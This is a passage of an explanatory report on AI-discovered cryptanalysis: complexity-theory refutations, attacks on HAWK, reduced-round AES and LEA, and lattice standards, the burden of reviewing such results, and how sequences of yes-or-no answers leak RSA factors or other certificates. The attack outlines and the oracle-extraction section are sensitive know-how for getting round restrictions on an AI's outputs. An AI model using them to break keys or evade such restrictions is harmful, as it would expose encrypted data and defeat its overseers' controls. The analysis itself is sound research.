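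The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis is a recent case. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and for decades people could improve on it only slightly. The hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. Claude found one that does, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, simplified it and lowered the exponent further, to 1.9992.

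The textbook method for 3SUM takes about 10¹⁸ steps on a billion numbers, or eleven and a half days at a trillion steps a second. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1.6% of that, or four and a half hours, if a step takes the same time in both methods. The new method would halve the work only on a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Its constant factors turn even the small saving into a loss. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call these factors "enormous" and describe the algorithms as potentially impractical in their current form. No widely used encryption scheme relies on 3SUM in any case, so the result gave attackers nothing to use, although it transformed a branch of theory.

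A lower exponent can make an algorithm faster in practice, but the exponent alone doesn't show whether it will. Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and programmers use it. In October 2026 OpenAI's model lowered the exponent to 2.25, but thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* cites a commentator who had not yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice.

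The largest gap between theory and practice concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted with AI in October 2026. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) uses switches to explain the underlying problem. There are n on/off switches and a list of rules, each naming up to three switches and a position for each. A setting of all the switches obeys a rule if at least one of the switches it names is in its named position. The task is to decide whether some setting obeys every rule, or to count the settings that do. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis held that any method's running time must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n.

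This sounds alarming for cryptography because many attacks can take the form of such a puzzle. To factor a 617-digit number, one could let the switches stand for the binary digits of its two unknown prime factors and write rules that force their product to equal the number. That would take tens of millions of rules, or about 2²⁵.

The new algorithms start to help only on far larger puzzles. OpenAI's takes about 2 to the power n/f(n) steps for n switches, where f(n) grows roughly like the square root of the number of digits in n, so doubling f(n) takes a number of switches with about four times as many digits. OpenAI gave no constants. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant were 3, the general method would be faster than trying every setting only above about 10¹²⁶ switches, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. They also traced the constants through OpenAI's proof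 for puzzles with only a few rules per switch, and found that it guarantees no saving until the combined number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Nobody could write down a puzzle large enough to benefit.

Anthropic's algorithm has a lower crossover point, which has already fallen. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares the algorithm with the best earlier ones on puzzles with as many rules as switches. Working with Claude models, Majdoddin lowered the crossover from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules to about 2⁴²⁰ the same month Anthropic's paper appeared. If crossovers could keep falling at that rate, knowing that an algorithm is galactic would offer little reassurance.

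But Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain on general puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, whatever its constants. A practical method would need a new idea as well as better engineering. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, says in *Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard's interview about the two refutations, that he expects "no immediate consequences for almost all people".

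### Shor's algorithm and the attack on SIKE

Shor's factoring algorithm of 1994 is a complete method for breaking RSA keys at the sizes in use. Anyone can read it, and almost all of it runs on an ordinary computer. The exception is the step that finds the period with which the powers of a number repeat modulo the number being factored. An ordinary computer can do this for a small number such as 3233, but for RSA keys in use the step needs a large quantum computer.

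When the powers of 3 are divided by 3233, the remainders repeat every 260 steps. Half of 260 is 130, and 3¹³⁰ leaves a remainder of 794. The square of 794 leaves a remainder of 1, so 794² − 1, which equals 793 × 795, is a multiple of 3233. Euclid's method then shows that 793 shares the factor 61 with 3233, and that 795 shares the factor 53. Some starting numbers fail, as 2 does here, and then one tries another.

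The hard step is finding the 260. For a real key, the repeat length usually has hundreds of digits, so an ordinary computer can't find it by stepping through the list. A large, reliable quantum computer could find it quickly, but nobody is known to have one. Therefore, although the theorem has been public for more than thirty years, its readers haven't been able to use it to break a real RSA key.

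The lack of a quantum computer gave defenders time, though less than it might seem. As AI Frontiers notes, an adversary can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists. A message that must stay secret for thirty years is therefore already at risk, because nobody can change the encryption on a copy the adversary has collected. A scarce ingredient protects secrets only until someone obtains it, and once the mathematics is public, building a quantum computer is a matter of money and engineering.

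SIKE was a post-quantum encryption scheme built on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves, and it had passed the early rounds of evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2022 researchers showed how to break it with about an hour of computation on a standard PC, AI Frontiers reports. The attack was a complete method that worked on the scheme itself, took little computation at the intended key size and required no scarce resources.

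The paper that broke SIKE did little damage because few people relied on the scheme yet, and the evaluators could drop it. If NIST had approved SIKE ten years earlier, the same paper would have let its readers decrypt a large part of the world's encrypted traffic. So the danger of a mathematical result also depends on when it appears, and a proof checker is not given that information.

SIKE also shows that a result can be published long before anyone uses it in an attack. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru based their attack on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, years before anyone proposed SIKE. Nobody reviewing the theorem for danger in 1997 could have found a target. If an AI had returned it as an answer that year, a cautious committee would have released it, and that decision would have been right given everything the committee could have known.

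### If P equals NP

The hard case is a proof that P = NP. P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle in polynomial time. If P equaled NP, a computer could find a certificate in polynomial time whenever it could check one quickly. Private keys are certificates of this kind, so every public-key scheme would have a polynomial-time attack. The question was still open in December 2026, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't resolve it.

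A proof that P = NP might not be much use to an attacker. According to The Block, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has long argued that P may well equal NP but that a proof might be of little help, because it would not necessarily show how to build the algorithm, and the algorithm might take too long to run. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *What would you do if you showed P=NP?* (2020) raises the same two possibilities, adding that the power of n in the running time might be enormous.

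A proof that gives no method can still meet the first of the five conditions, because Leonid Levin already described a method, universal search, in 1973. It runs every possible program and checks the outputs.

In outline, for factoring, it goes like this:

1. List all programs by their length in bits, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another.
2. In round k, give each program of length ℓ up to k a total of 2^(k−ℓ) steps. A program of 10 bits gets one step in round 10, two in round 11 and four in round 12.
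3. Whenever a program prints a number, check whether it is a factor of the key. Stop at the first success.

The rule about the language limits the total work in round k to at most 2^k steps. Suppose some program of length ℓ finds the factor and has it checked within t steps. The search reaches that program's answer after at most about 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps. The length ℓ is the same for every key, so 2^ℓ is a constant factor. If a polynomial-time factoring program exists, Levin's search also runs in polynomial time, even though nobody knows which program it will find.

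The constant factor makes the search far too slow to use. Suppose the best factoring program were 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, and needed 2⁴⁰ steps for a 2048-bit key. The search would take up to 2¹⁰⁴² steps, while trying every candidate for the smaller of the key's two factors would take at most 2¹⁰²⁴. For a program a million characters long, the constant would be about 2^8,000,000.

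Levin's search never stops if the answer it is looking for does not exist, so it is poorly suited to yes-or-no questions. A codebreaker wouldn't have this problem, because every RSA key has factors to find. The search is useless for breaking RSA only because it requires too much computation.

A proof that P = NP with no algorithm in it would therefore show that a program anyone could already write runs in polynomial time, but it would not make that program any faster. This weakens the distinction between knowing that a method exists and having one. For keys and other answers that are easy to check, a method always exists in principle, so the reader's capability depends on whether they have enough computing power to run it. A proof that also gave the fast program, or enough detail to narrow the search to a few candidates, could give the reader a method they can use in practice.

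If the program were practical, the damage could be severe, though opinions differ on whether the benefits would outweigh it. The Computational Complexity post cites the view of Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog, that better science and engineering would far outweigh the loss of modern cryptography. The post suggests that people could carry a billion random bits on a thumb drive and use them as a one-time pad, but raises the question of how much harm the transition would do. One commenter objects that people would still need a safe way to distribute the keys. Another adds that switching to new encryption could not protect messages already sent. Both objections hold even if Fortnow is right about the long run.

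A proof that P does not equal NP would not make encryption safe, because, as K33's analysts point out, people could still find faster attacks on the particular schemes in use. The conjecture concerns the hardest instances of a problem, while a cryptographic scheme needs instances that are hard nearly every time someone generates a key. Factoring might also be easy even if other problems in NP are hard.

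### What would survive without public-key encryption

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in which problems are hard and what people can do with them, and nobody has proved which one we live in.

| World | What is hard | What cryptography is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Essentially nothing in NP, as if P = NP with a practical method | One-time pads, which rely on no hardness assumption |
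| Heuristica | Some instances, but people almost never come across them | One-time pads |
| Pessiland | Many instances, but nobody can create one together with its solution | One-time pads |
| Minicrypt | Reversing certain functions that are easy to compute | Symmetric encryption with short keys, hashes and signatures |
| Cryptomania | Breaking public-key encryption as well | All of these, and secret messages between strangers |

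Hard puzzles are common in Pessiland, but cryptography needs puzzles that are hard for everyone except the person who made them. The owner of an RSA key, for example, chooses the primes and then multiplies them, so they already know the solution. In Pessiland, no method like this produces hard puzzles.

Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. AI Frontiers argues that we probably live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, because there are so many ways to scramble data that no single trick is likely to undo them all. Public-key encryption depends on a handful of highly structured operations, and some of those have already been broken. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer quoted in the article, thinks that aliens with better mathematics would threaten public-key schemes but not the "nonlinear muddle" of symmetric ones. This argument is not a proof, but it gives good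 reason to expect an AI's discoveries to weaken public-key encryption first.

Signatures would survive in Minicrypt, even though RSA signatures use the same keys as RSA encryption, because a signature needs only a one-way function, as a scheme by Leslie Lamport shows. To prepare to sign a single bit, the owner picks two long random numbers, keeps them secret and publishes the hash of each. The owner then reveals the first number to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed number and comparing the result with the published hash. A forger would have to reverse the hash function to find the number that the owner kept secret. Each pair of numbers works only once, so practical versions manage many pairs. The Block reports that the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is working towards introducing hash-based cryptography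 by 2029.

If someone proved that public-key encryption was impossible and supplied a practical attack on every scheme, people could still encrypt stored files, sign software updates and use cryptocurrencies, but they could no longer agree on a secret key with a stranger over an open line. AI Frontiers describes two workarounds. Users of a messaging app could meet in person and scan a code from each other's phones. For websites, everyone could share a key with a trusted intermediary, much as a SIM card holds a key shared with a phone company, and the intermediary would hand out a fresh key for each connection. The intermediary could also read everything, and a government could order it to. That danger would be reduced, but not removed, if the role were split among five providers in different countries and any three had to cooperate to reconstruct a key.

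A break this general would also leave defenders with fewer options. When one public-key scheme is broken, as SIKE was, they can switch to another. If every public-key scheme were broken at once, they would have to rely on keys delivered by hand or on a chip.

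## How dangerous are the cryptographic attacks by AI that have been published?

As of early December 2026, AI developers had published no mathematical attack found by their systems that lets a reader break a cryptographic scheme in use. Most of the published attacks include a complete method, and some run on a single computer. But the cheap ones work only on practice versions, weakened versions or designs that nobody adopted, and the one attack on widely used schemes would cost more than anyone could ever pay. The table sorts the main results by three of the five conditions for a dangerous result.

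| Target | Is there a public method? | Is it affordable? | Is the target in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice version of a signature scheme | Yes | Yes, a few hours on one server | No |
| HAWK-512, a version meant for use | Yes | No, roughly 2⁸¹ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations | No |
| 7 of the 10 rounds of AES | Yes | No, 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | No, only the full cipher is |
| 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices | Not yet | Yes, under an hour on a desktop computer | No, only the full cipher is |
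| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards | Yes | No, far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations | Yes |

All of these attacks target the mathematics. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the first four, had earlier found vulnerabilities in several major encryption libraries, but those came from programmers' mistakes, which a patch can fix. Ivezic (2026), in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, points out that no patch can fix a weakness in a scheme's design. Users have to change the scheme's parameters or replace the scheme.

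### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST advanced nine signature schemes to the third round of a post-quantum competition in May 2026, and HAWK was the only one based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. A set of arrows describes the lattice if whole-number combinations of them reach every point.

Suppose the secret key is the pair of arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which together reach every point in the plane with whole-number coordinates. The public key gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and the sum 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which fixes the angle between them. An attacker can forge signatures with any pair of whole-number arrows that has the same three values. A few guesses will find such a pair in two dimensions, but the work grows exponentially with the dimension, and HAWK-512 has 1,024 dimensions.

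HAWK builds its arrows from polynomials, which keeps the keys short but also gives the lattice symmetries, meaning ways to move the grid exactly onto itself. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that anyone who knew a symmetry beyond the obvious ones could reduce the search for the key to a lattice of at most half the size. Nobody knew of such a symmetry in HAWK until Claude found one. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack, which in outline goes like this:

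1. Flip the sign of the variable in every polynomial of the secret key, so that 3 + 2x becomes 3 − 2x. Some matrix V turns the original key into the flipped one.
2. The attacker knows neither key, but V has to satisfy linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. For HAWK-512, the solutions form a lattice of only 512 dimensions, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
3. Find the shortest vectors, which takes searches in at most 257 dimensions. A simple test picks out V, which supplies the missing symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles's method then recovers a working key.

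One such search in d dimensions is commonly estimated to take 2^(0.292d) operations. HAWK's designers had expected an attacker on HAWK-256 to need d = 211, but the new attack needs only 129. This reduces a search from about 2⁶² operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 16 million. (Anthropic's announcement gave the earlier figure as 2⁶⁴, but the paper gives 2⁶².) Straznickas and Weis recovered two HAWK-256 keys, each within a few hours on one 96-core server, and confirmed that the keys produced valid signatures.

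HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 as a target for cryptanalysts, not for actual use. For HAWK-512, the proven number of operations needed for the whole attack falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸, and a less rigorous estimate puts it near 2⁸¹. Even at 2⁸¹, a machine doing a trillion operations a second would need over 60,000 years, and Straznickas and Weis did not attempt the attack on HAWK-512.

Anthropic estimated that finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. Several copies of Claude worked together. They nearly lost the key idea when one copy rejected it as infeasible, but another showed how to make it work. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice.

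Other people using other models had nearly matched Anthropic's result. Ivezic reports that Hengyi Luo posted a weaker attack on HAWK that GPT-5.6 had produced by a different mathematical route. The preprint is dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement.

Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about its attack in June. The designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026). Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's strength, but short keys were one of its main attractions. Nobody had yet built anything on HAWK, so the attack put no current users at risk and kept future users from relying on a weak scheme.

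### Seven rounds of AES and thirteen of LEA

AES with a 128-bit key scrambles a 16-byte block by repeating the same round ten times. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, then shuffles and mixes the bytes and adds key material. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Claude's attack works on seven rounds and improves on one that three researchers published in 2013.

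In the 2013 attack, the attacker first fills an enormous table with the patterns that the four middle rounds can produce. The attacker then guesses nine bytes of key material, uses the guess to strip away the outer rounds, and looks up the resulting pattern in the table. A wrong guess almost never gives a match. A byte has 256 possible values, so each byte the attacker doesn't have to guess divides the number of guesses by 256.

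Claude found a way to recognise a pattern without knowing one of the nine bytes. The unknown byte distorts the values in the pattern, but only in a restricted way, because the S-box follows a simple algebraic rule. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, multiplying 2, 5 and 11 by 4 and adding 7 gives 15, 27 and 51. Someone who doesn't know the 4 or the 7 can still match the two lists, because (5 − 2) / (11 − 2) and (27 − 15) / (51 − 15) both equal one third. Claude built a "fingerprint" from similar ratios in the arithmetic that AES uses.

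Computing the fingerprint in the obvious way would have cancelled the whole saving. Claude also found shortcuts that cut the work for each table entry from about 2¹⁹ lookups to fewer than 400. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* puts the running time of the improved attack at between 2⁸⁹ and 2⁹¹ encryptions, down from 2⁹⁹. The claim that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster comes from this comparison.

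An attacker would gain much less than that suggests. Before this computation starts, the victim has to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion blocks a second. Claude's idea did not reduce that number. Ivezic prefers the figure for a version that balances data against computation, in which the complexity falls from 2⁹⁹ to a little over 2⁹⁶, a factor of six or seven. The full cipher has three more rounds, which put it far beyond the reach of this attack, and the best attacks on it are still only about four times faster than trying every key.

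People apparently found the same weakness too. On 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, four academics submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which improves the same 2013 attack by exploiting the same algebraic rule in the S-box. They remark that the rule was well studied but that its usefulness for attacks of this kind had "surprisingly remained unexamined". The two groups probably reached the idea independently, since a day is very little time to write such a paper in response.

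The result on LEA, the Lightweight Encryption Algorithm, was a much larger advance. LEA is an international standard for devices with little power or memory. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds was impractical because it needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ units of work. Anthropic reports that Claude's attack recovers a key from fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted blocks (about 17 gigabytes) in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic announced this before publishing the method, so readers learned that 13 rounds are weak but not how to break them. The full cipher has 11 more rounds, and no known attack breaks all 24.

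Ivezic thinks the greater danger lies with ciphers that few experts have examined, such as proprietary designs in industrial equipment and embedded devices. Some of them may remain unbroken only because nobody competent has tried to break them. That is plausible, given how quickly 13 rounds of a published standard were broken. Owners of such equipment often can't replace its cipher. However, none of the published attacks is on a proprietary cipher.

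### Benchmarks and challenge keys

CryptanalysisBench gives a broader view of what AI models can do against cryptographic designs. Anthropic built it with academics from several universities, and Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, quotes its main results. Its 191 tasks fall into three tiers:

- Tier 1 has schemes that people already know how to break in practice.
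- Tier 2 has schemes with no known practical break, both at full strength and in scaled-down versions.
- Tier 3 is a challenge set of schemes in real use.

Each of five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in Tier 1. In Tier 2, each broke between 6 and 12 schemes at full strength and between 24 and 61 of the scaled-down versions. The Tier 1 scores are weak evidence of new ability because a model may have read about the known attacks in training. The Tier 2 scores are better evidence. One of the five, GLM-5.2, has downloadable weights, so its developer can't stop anyone from using it to look for attacks.

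The benchmark also produced an attack on SpoC, a design for encrypting messages and detecting tampering. According to Ivezic, two Claude models independently found how to recover its full 128-bit key with only two queries to a system that uses it. The attack works on the unmodified design at full strength and would have been disastrous if SpoC had been in use, but SpoC never became a deployed standard. Another model found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a scheme for agreeing on keys, and turned it into a working attack. KINDI never became a deployed standard either.

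McEliece encryption belongs to a different family. Its public key is a disguised error-correcting code. The sender deliberately adds errors to the message, and only someone who knows the code's hidden structure can remove them efficiently. According to Ivezic, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen announced in July 2026 that an AI-assisted variant of an existing attack had uncovered the hidden structure in several previously unsolved challenge keys. Researchers publish such keys to measure progress, so solving one harms nobody. The method matters more than the solved keys because others can try to extend it to larger keys.

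The factoring of RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, in September 2026 took a great deal of computing and gave attackers no faster way to factor other numbers, so 617-digit keys remain far out of reach. Anyone can check the two published factors by multiplying them, but they apply only to RSA-896, which isn't used to protect anything.

### A quantum attack on the post-quantum standards

On 30 November 2026, after two weeks of rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results that an unreleased version of Claude had found. One paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures. Both standards are in use, unlike HAWK. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM protects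 about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, usually together with an older scheme.

Both standards hide a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is the pair (3, 5), and every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 17. With the coefficients 2 and 7, the correct result is 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7. The owner adds a small random error, say 1, and publishes the coefficients and the result 8. Without the errors, two such equations would be enough to solve for the secret with school algebra. With errors and hundreds of unknowns, the same method magnifies the errors until the answer is useless, so the best known attacks search for short vectors in a lattice instead.

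In an unstructured scheme, the coefficients of every equation are random and independent, so public keys are large. Structured schemes save space by deriving most rows of coefficients from others. For example, the row after 2, 7, 1, 8 might be −8, 2, 7, 1. Each number moves one place to the right, and the last one moves to the front with its sign changed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of n = 256 rows, so each block needs 256 numbers instead of 65,536. Claude's algorithm exploits this kind of structure.

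The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. In a made-up example, an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)⁴. At n = 256, log₂ n is 8, so the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The two take the same number of steps at n = 65,536, and the new attack is faster for larger n.

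The real algorithm has the same weakness. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, saw the results before publication and called the attack galactic. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* ("Anthropic shakes post-quantum cryptography") reports the group's assessment that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would come nowhere near breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The older attacks need far less computation, but still far too much to be practical. The new attack gains little against stronger versions of the standards, because its advantage appears only as n grows, and those versions use more blocks but keep n at 256.

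Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* estimates that the attack would also need billions of reliable quantum bits, while today's largest machines have a few thousand error-prone ones. A machine that large could already break RSA easily. The need for one is only partly reassuring, because people are adopting ML-KEM specifically to protect against such machines.

The other three papers are better news for defenders. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that they show how a solution to one lattice problem would help to solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Linking two problems can be reassuring, because if a fast attack on a scheme would also solve a problem that no one has managed to solve, the attack probably doesn't exist. Thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes Anthropic's conclusion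 that the papers raise its confidence in unstructured lattices and lower its long-term confidence in structured ones. Anthropic tried and failed to extend the quantum attack into a practical threat.

The attacks on HAWK, AES and structured lattices exploit regularities that designers chose on purpose. In HAWK and ML-KEM the regularity keeps keys small, and in AES's S-box it gives provable resistance to another type of attack. This fits the expectation that AI will do most damage to highly structured schemes. It is also a reason to interpret the lattice result cautiously, since the structure remains in the standards for others to study. CIRG expects people to improve the lattice attack soon, and considers it an open question whether improvements could ever threaten the standards. IT-Administrator reports that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has also led to slightly faster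 attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer.

Breaking RSA with the known quantum attack requires a more capable quantum computer than anyone has yet built, but AI may be making the attack easier to carry out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper of 23 November 2026 in which AI-assisted optimisation made the attack on 2048-bit RSA keys more efficient. Any reduction in the hardware required brings forward the day when someone can use the attack. Such an improvement may matter sooner than a new algorithm for lattices, though it looks more modest.

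### A week to find and a month to check

Claude found its attack on seven-round AES in a week. Nasr and Carlini then spent several hundred hours over nearly a month making sure it was correct and writing it up. They are not specialists in cryptography, and specialists might have been quicker. But nobody could check the attack by running it, since it takes at least 2⁸⁹ steps.

The researchers checked the attack in parts. They proved that the fingerprint always recognises the right key, and used Lean to prove that it rejects wrong keys with high probability. They measured how long the main steps take on a real computer. They also ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. At that size, the attack takes far more work than trying every key and is useful only as a test.

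The attacks on HAWK-256 and LEA were much easier to confirm, because one can generate a random key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. This helps anyone who has to judge an AI's results before release, since a reviewer can also afford to try any attack that is within the means of ordinary criminals. Reviewers should therefore be able to identify the most urgent cases within hours or days.

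The test fails for attacks that need more computing power than a reviewer has but no more than a government could obtain. Suppose an attack takes 100,000 times as much computation as the one on HAWK-256. If the work can be divided, a large intelligence agency could run it on 100,000 servers, while a small review team would have to rely on calculation and scaled-down versions of the attack, as Nasr and Carlini did. Calculation is slow even for experts. CIRG's members had the lattice results for two weeks before publication but still called their statement an initial assessment.

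Reviewers could also fall behind. If an AI produced one attack like the one on AES every week, and a pair of reviewers took a month to check each one, about 40 attacks would be unreviewed after a year. The laboratory would have to hire more reviewers, leave the results unused, or release some that nobody had understood. Ivezic reports that Saarinen has proposed that people who publish AI-assisted attacks should always supply either a computer-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. That would shift most of the work from the reviewers to the AI.

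Proofs are a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is, however, because they give only an upper limit on the number of operations it needs. The attack on HAWK-512 provably needs at most 2¹⁰⁸ operations but probably needs about 2⁸¹, which is over a hundred million times fewer. A committee that released every attack with a proven limit above 2¹⁰⁰ operations would have judged this one safe based on a correct proof.

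## How much can a series of yes-or-no answers give away?

A laboratory that finds it too hard to judge whole attacks could let its AI return only yes-or-no answers. A single answer rarely helps a reader much, but people can ask many questions and choose each one based on the earlier answers.

### Factoring with verdicts

The smaller factor of 3233 is at most 56, because 57 × 57 is 3249. That leaves 55 candidates, from 2 to 56. A questioner can keep asking whether 3233 has a factor between 2 and k, each time choosing k near the middle of the remaining candidates:

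| k | Is there a factor between 2 and k? | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | No | 30 to 56 |
| 43 | No | 44 to 56 |
| 50 | No | 51 to 56 |
| 53 | Yes | 51 to 53 |
| 52 | No | 53 |

The AI has never stated a factor, but its five one-bit answers leave only 53, which is enough to work out the private key.

Each answer roughly halves the list, so a list twice as long needs only one more question. A 2048-bit RSA key is the product of two 1024-bit primes. The first bit of such a prime is always 1, which leaves at most 2¹⁰²³ candidates, so 1,023 answers are enough to identify one of them. That takes 17 minutes at one question a second, or nearly three years at one a day, and some keys stay in use longer.

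Limiting the number of questions per person would do little to stop people who cooperate. A thousand people could each ask about a different bit of the smaller prime, such as whether the tenth bit is a 1, and then combine their answers.

A ban on questions about factors would also be hard to enforce, because other questions can reveal the factors too. Suppose someone asks how many of the numbers from 1 to 3233 share no factor greater than 1 with 3233. The answer is 3120, the number that the owner of the key had to keep secret. The two primes must then add up to 3233 − 3120 + 1 = 114, so their average is 57. Since 57² exceeds 3233 by 16, which is 4², the primes are 57 − 4 = 53 and 57 + 4 = 61. *On oracle factoring of integers* (2019) gives a less obvious example, in which the number of points on certain elliptic curves modulo n is enough to find a factor of almost every n. To enforce the ban,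 a reviewer would have to recognise all such questions.

### Half of one prime is enough

In *Efficient Factoring Based on Partial Information*, Rivest and Shamir (1986) asked how many yes-or-no answers someone must be given to factor an n-bit number quickly. They had in mind codebreakers who learn part of a secret from lost equipment or poor electrical shielding. If the number is the product of two equally long primes, n/2 answers are enough, because they can spell out one of the primes. Rivest and Shamir reduced this to about n/3, or 683 answers for a 2048-bit key.

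Their method asks for the leading two thirds of one prime and calculates the rest. A decimal version shows how. Suppose a codebreaker knows that one factor of 3233 is 50 + x and the other is 60 + y, where x and y are single digits. Multiplying these out and subtracting 3000 gives

60x + 50y + xy = 233.

The term xy is small compared with the others, so the codebreaker ignores it at first and looks for digits that make 60x + 50y close to 233. Setting x = 3 and y = 1 gives 230, and xy adds the missing 3. With a 2048-bit key, x and y have about 341 bits each, so trying every value is infeasible, but there are efficient methods for finding whole numbers that fit an approximate equation of this kind.

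Coppersmith (1996), in *Finding a Small Root of a Bivariate Integer Equation*, needed only n/4 bits, which is half the bits of one prime, or 512 answers for a 2048-bit key. He starts from the same equation but multiplies it by x, y, xy and so on to get more equations. He then treats x, y, xy, x²y and the other products as separate unknowns. Most of them appear in several equations, so the information each extra equation adds outweighs the new unknowns it introduces. A search for short vectors in a lattice then produces a second, different equation that x and y must satisfy, and the two equations together are easy to solve.

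This also works in practice. In *Finding Small Roots of Bivariate Integer Polynomial Equations*, Coron gives a simpler version that is just as efficient for large numbers, and tests it by factoring RSA numbers whose leading bits are known. According to *Lattice-based Integer Factorization*, researchers have also used Coppersmith's result to extend the attack on keys that share a prime.

*On the Oracle Complexity of Factoring Integers* (Maurer, 1995) showed that the number of answers can be reduced further, to any fixed fraction of n, however small, if the key is long enough and a plausible conjecture about numbers is true. Modulo a prime p, the number of points on an elliptic curve is always close to p. If that number has only small prime factors, Hendrik Lenstra's method can use the curve to find p quickly. Such curves are rare, and finding one is the hard part. Maurer's codebreaker generates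 a long list of curves and asks for the position of one that works, rather than for bits of a prime.

For a 2048-bit key, the usual estimates suggest that about one curve in 2⁹⁵ would let a codebreaker find the factors with about 2⁵² point additions. About a hundred answers could therefore identify a suitable curve. But the AI would have to find that curve first, which could mean searching through about 2⁹⁵ curves even if it already knew both primes. Maurer assumes an oracle with unlimited computing power, and Rivest and Shamir also ignore the computation needed to answer. Coppersmith's questions are easy for any AI that has factored the key, because it only has to read off the bits. His figure of 512 is therefore a better guide to how many answers would break a key in practice.

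Maurer points out that a codebreaker can guess a small number of missing answers and check the result. Someone with 492 of the 512 answers could run Coppersmith's method on each of the million or so possibilities for the other 20.

### Extracting any certificate

The same approach works for anything that a computer can recognise when it sees it. A certificate might be a password that matches a stored hash, an input that crashes a program, or a factoring program that has a valid proof. To extract one, the questioner does the following:

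1. Ask whether there is a certificate shorter than m bits, and vary m until the shortest length is clear.
2. Ask whether a certificate of that length begins with 0. If not, it begins with 1.
3. Keep the bits found so far and ask whether a certificate begins with those bits followed by a 0. Repeat until every bit is known.
4. Check the finished certificate.

After the first step, finding an n-bit certificate takes n questions. More generally, computer scientists ask when being able to decide whether a solution exists makes it possible to find one. Bellare and Goldwasser (2023), in *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, call this a basic question about NP. Being able to decide is well known to be enough for the hardest problems in NP, which include the switch puzzles behind the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

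To extract a solution from yes-or-no answers, the questioner must be free to vary the question. Khan warns in *Polynomial Time Reduction* that a method can decide a question without finding a solution. Primality tests, for example, don't produce factors, so operators who allowed only the question "Is this number composite?" could answer it for every key without endangering any of them.

### Why a "no" needs its own proof

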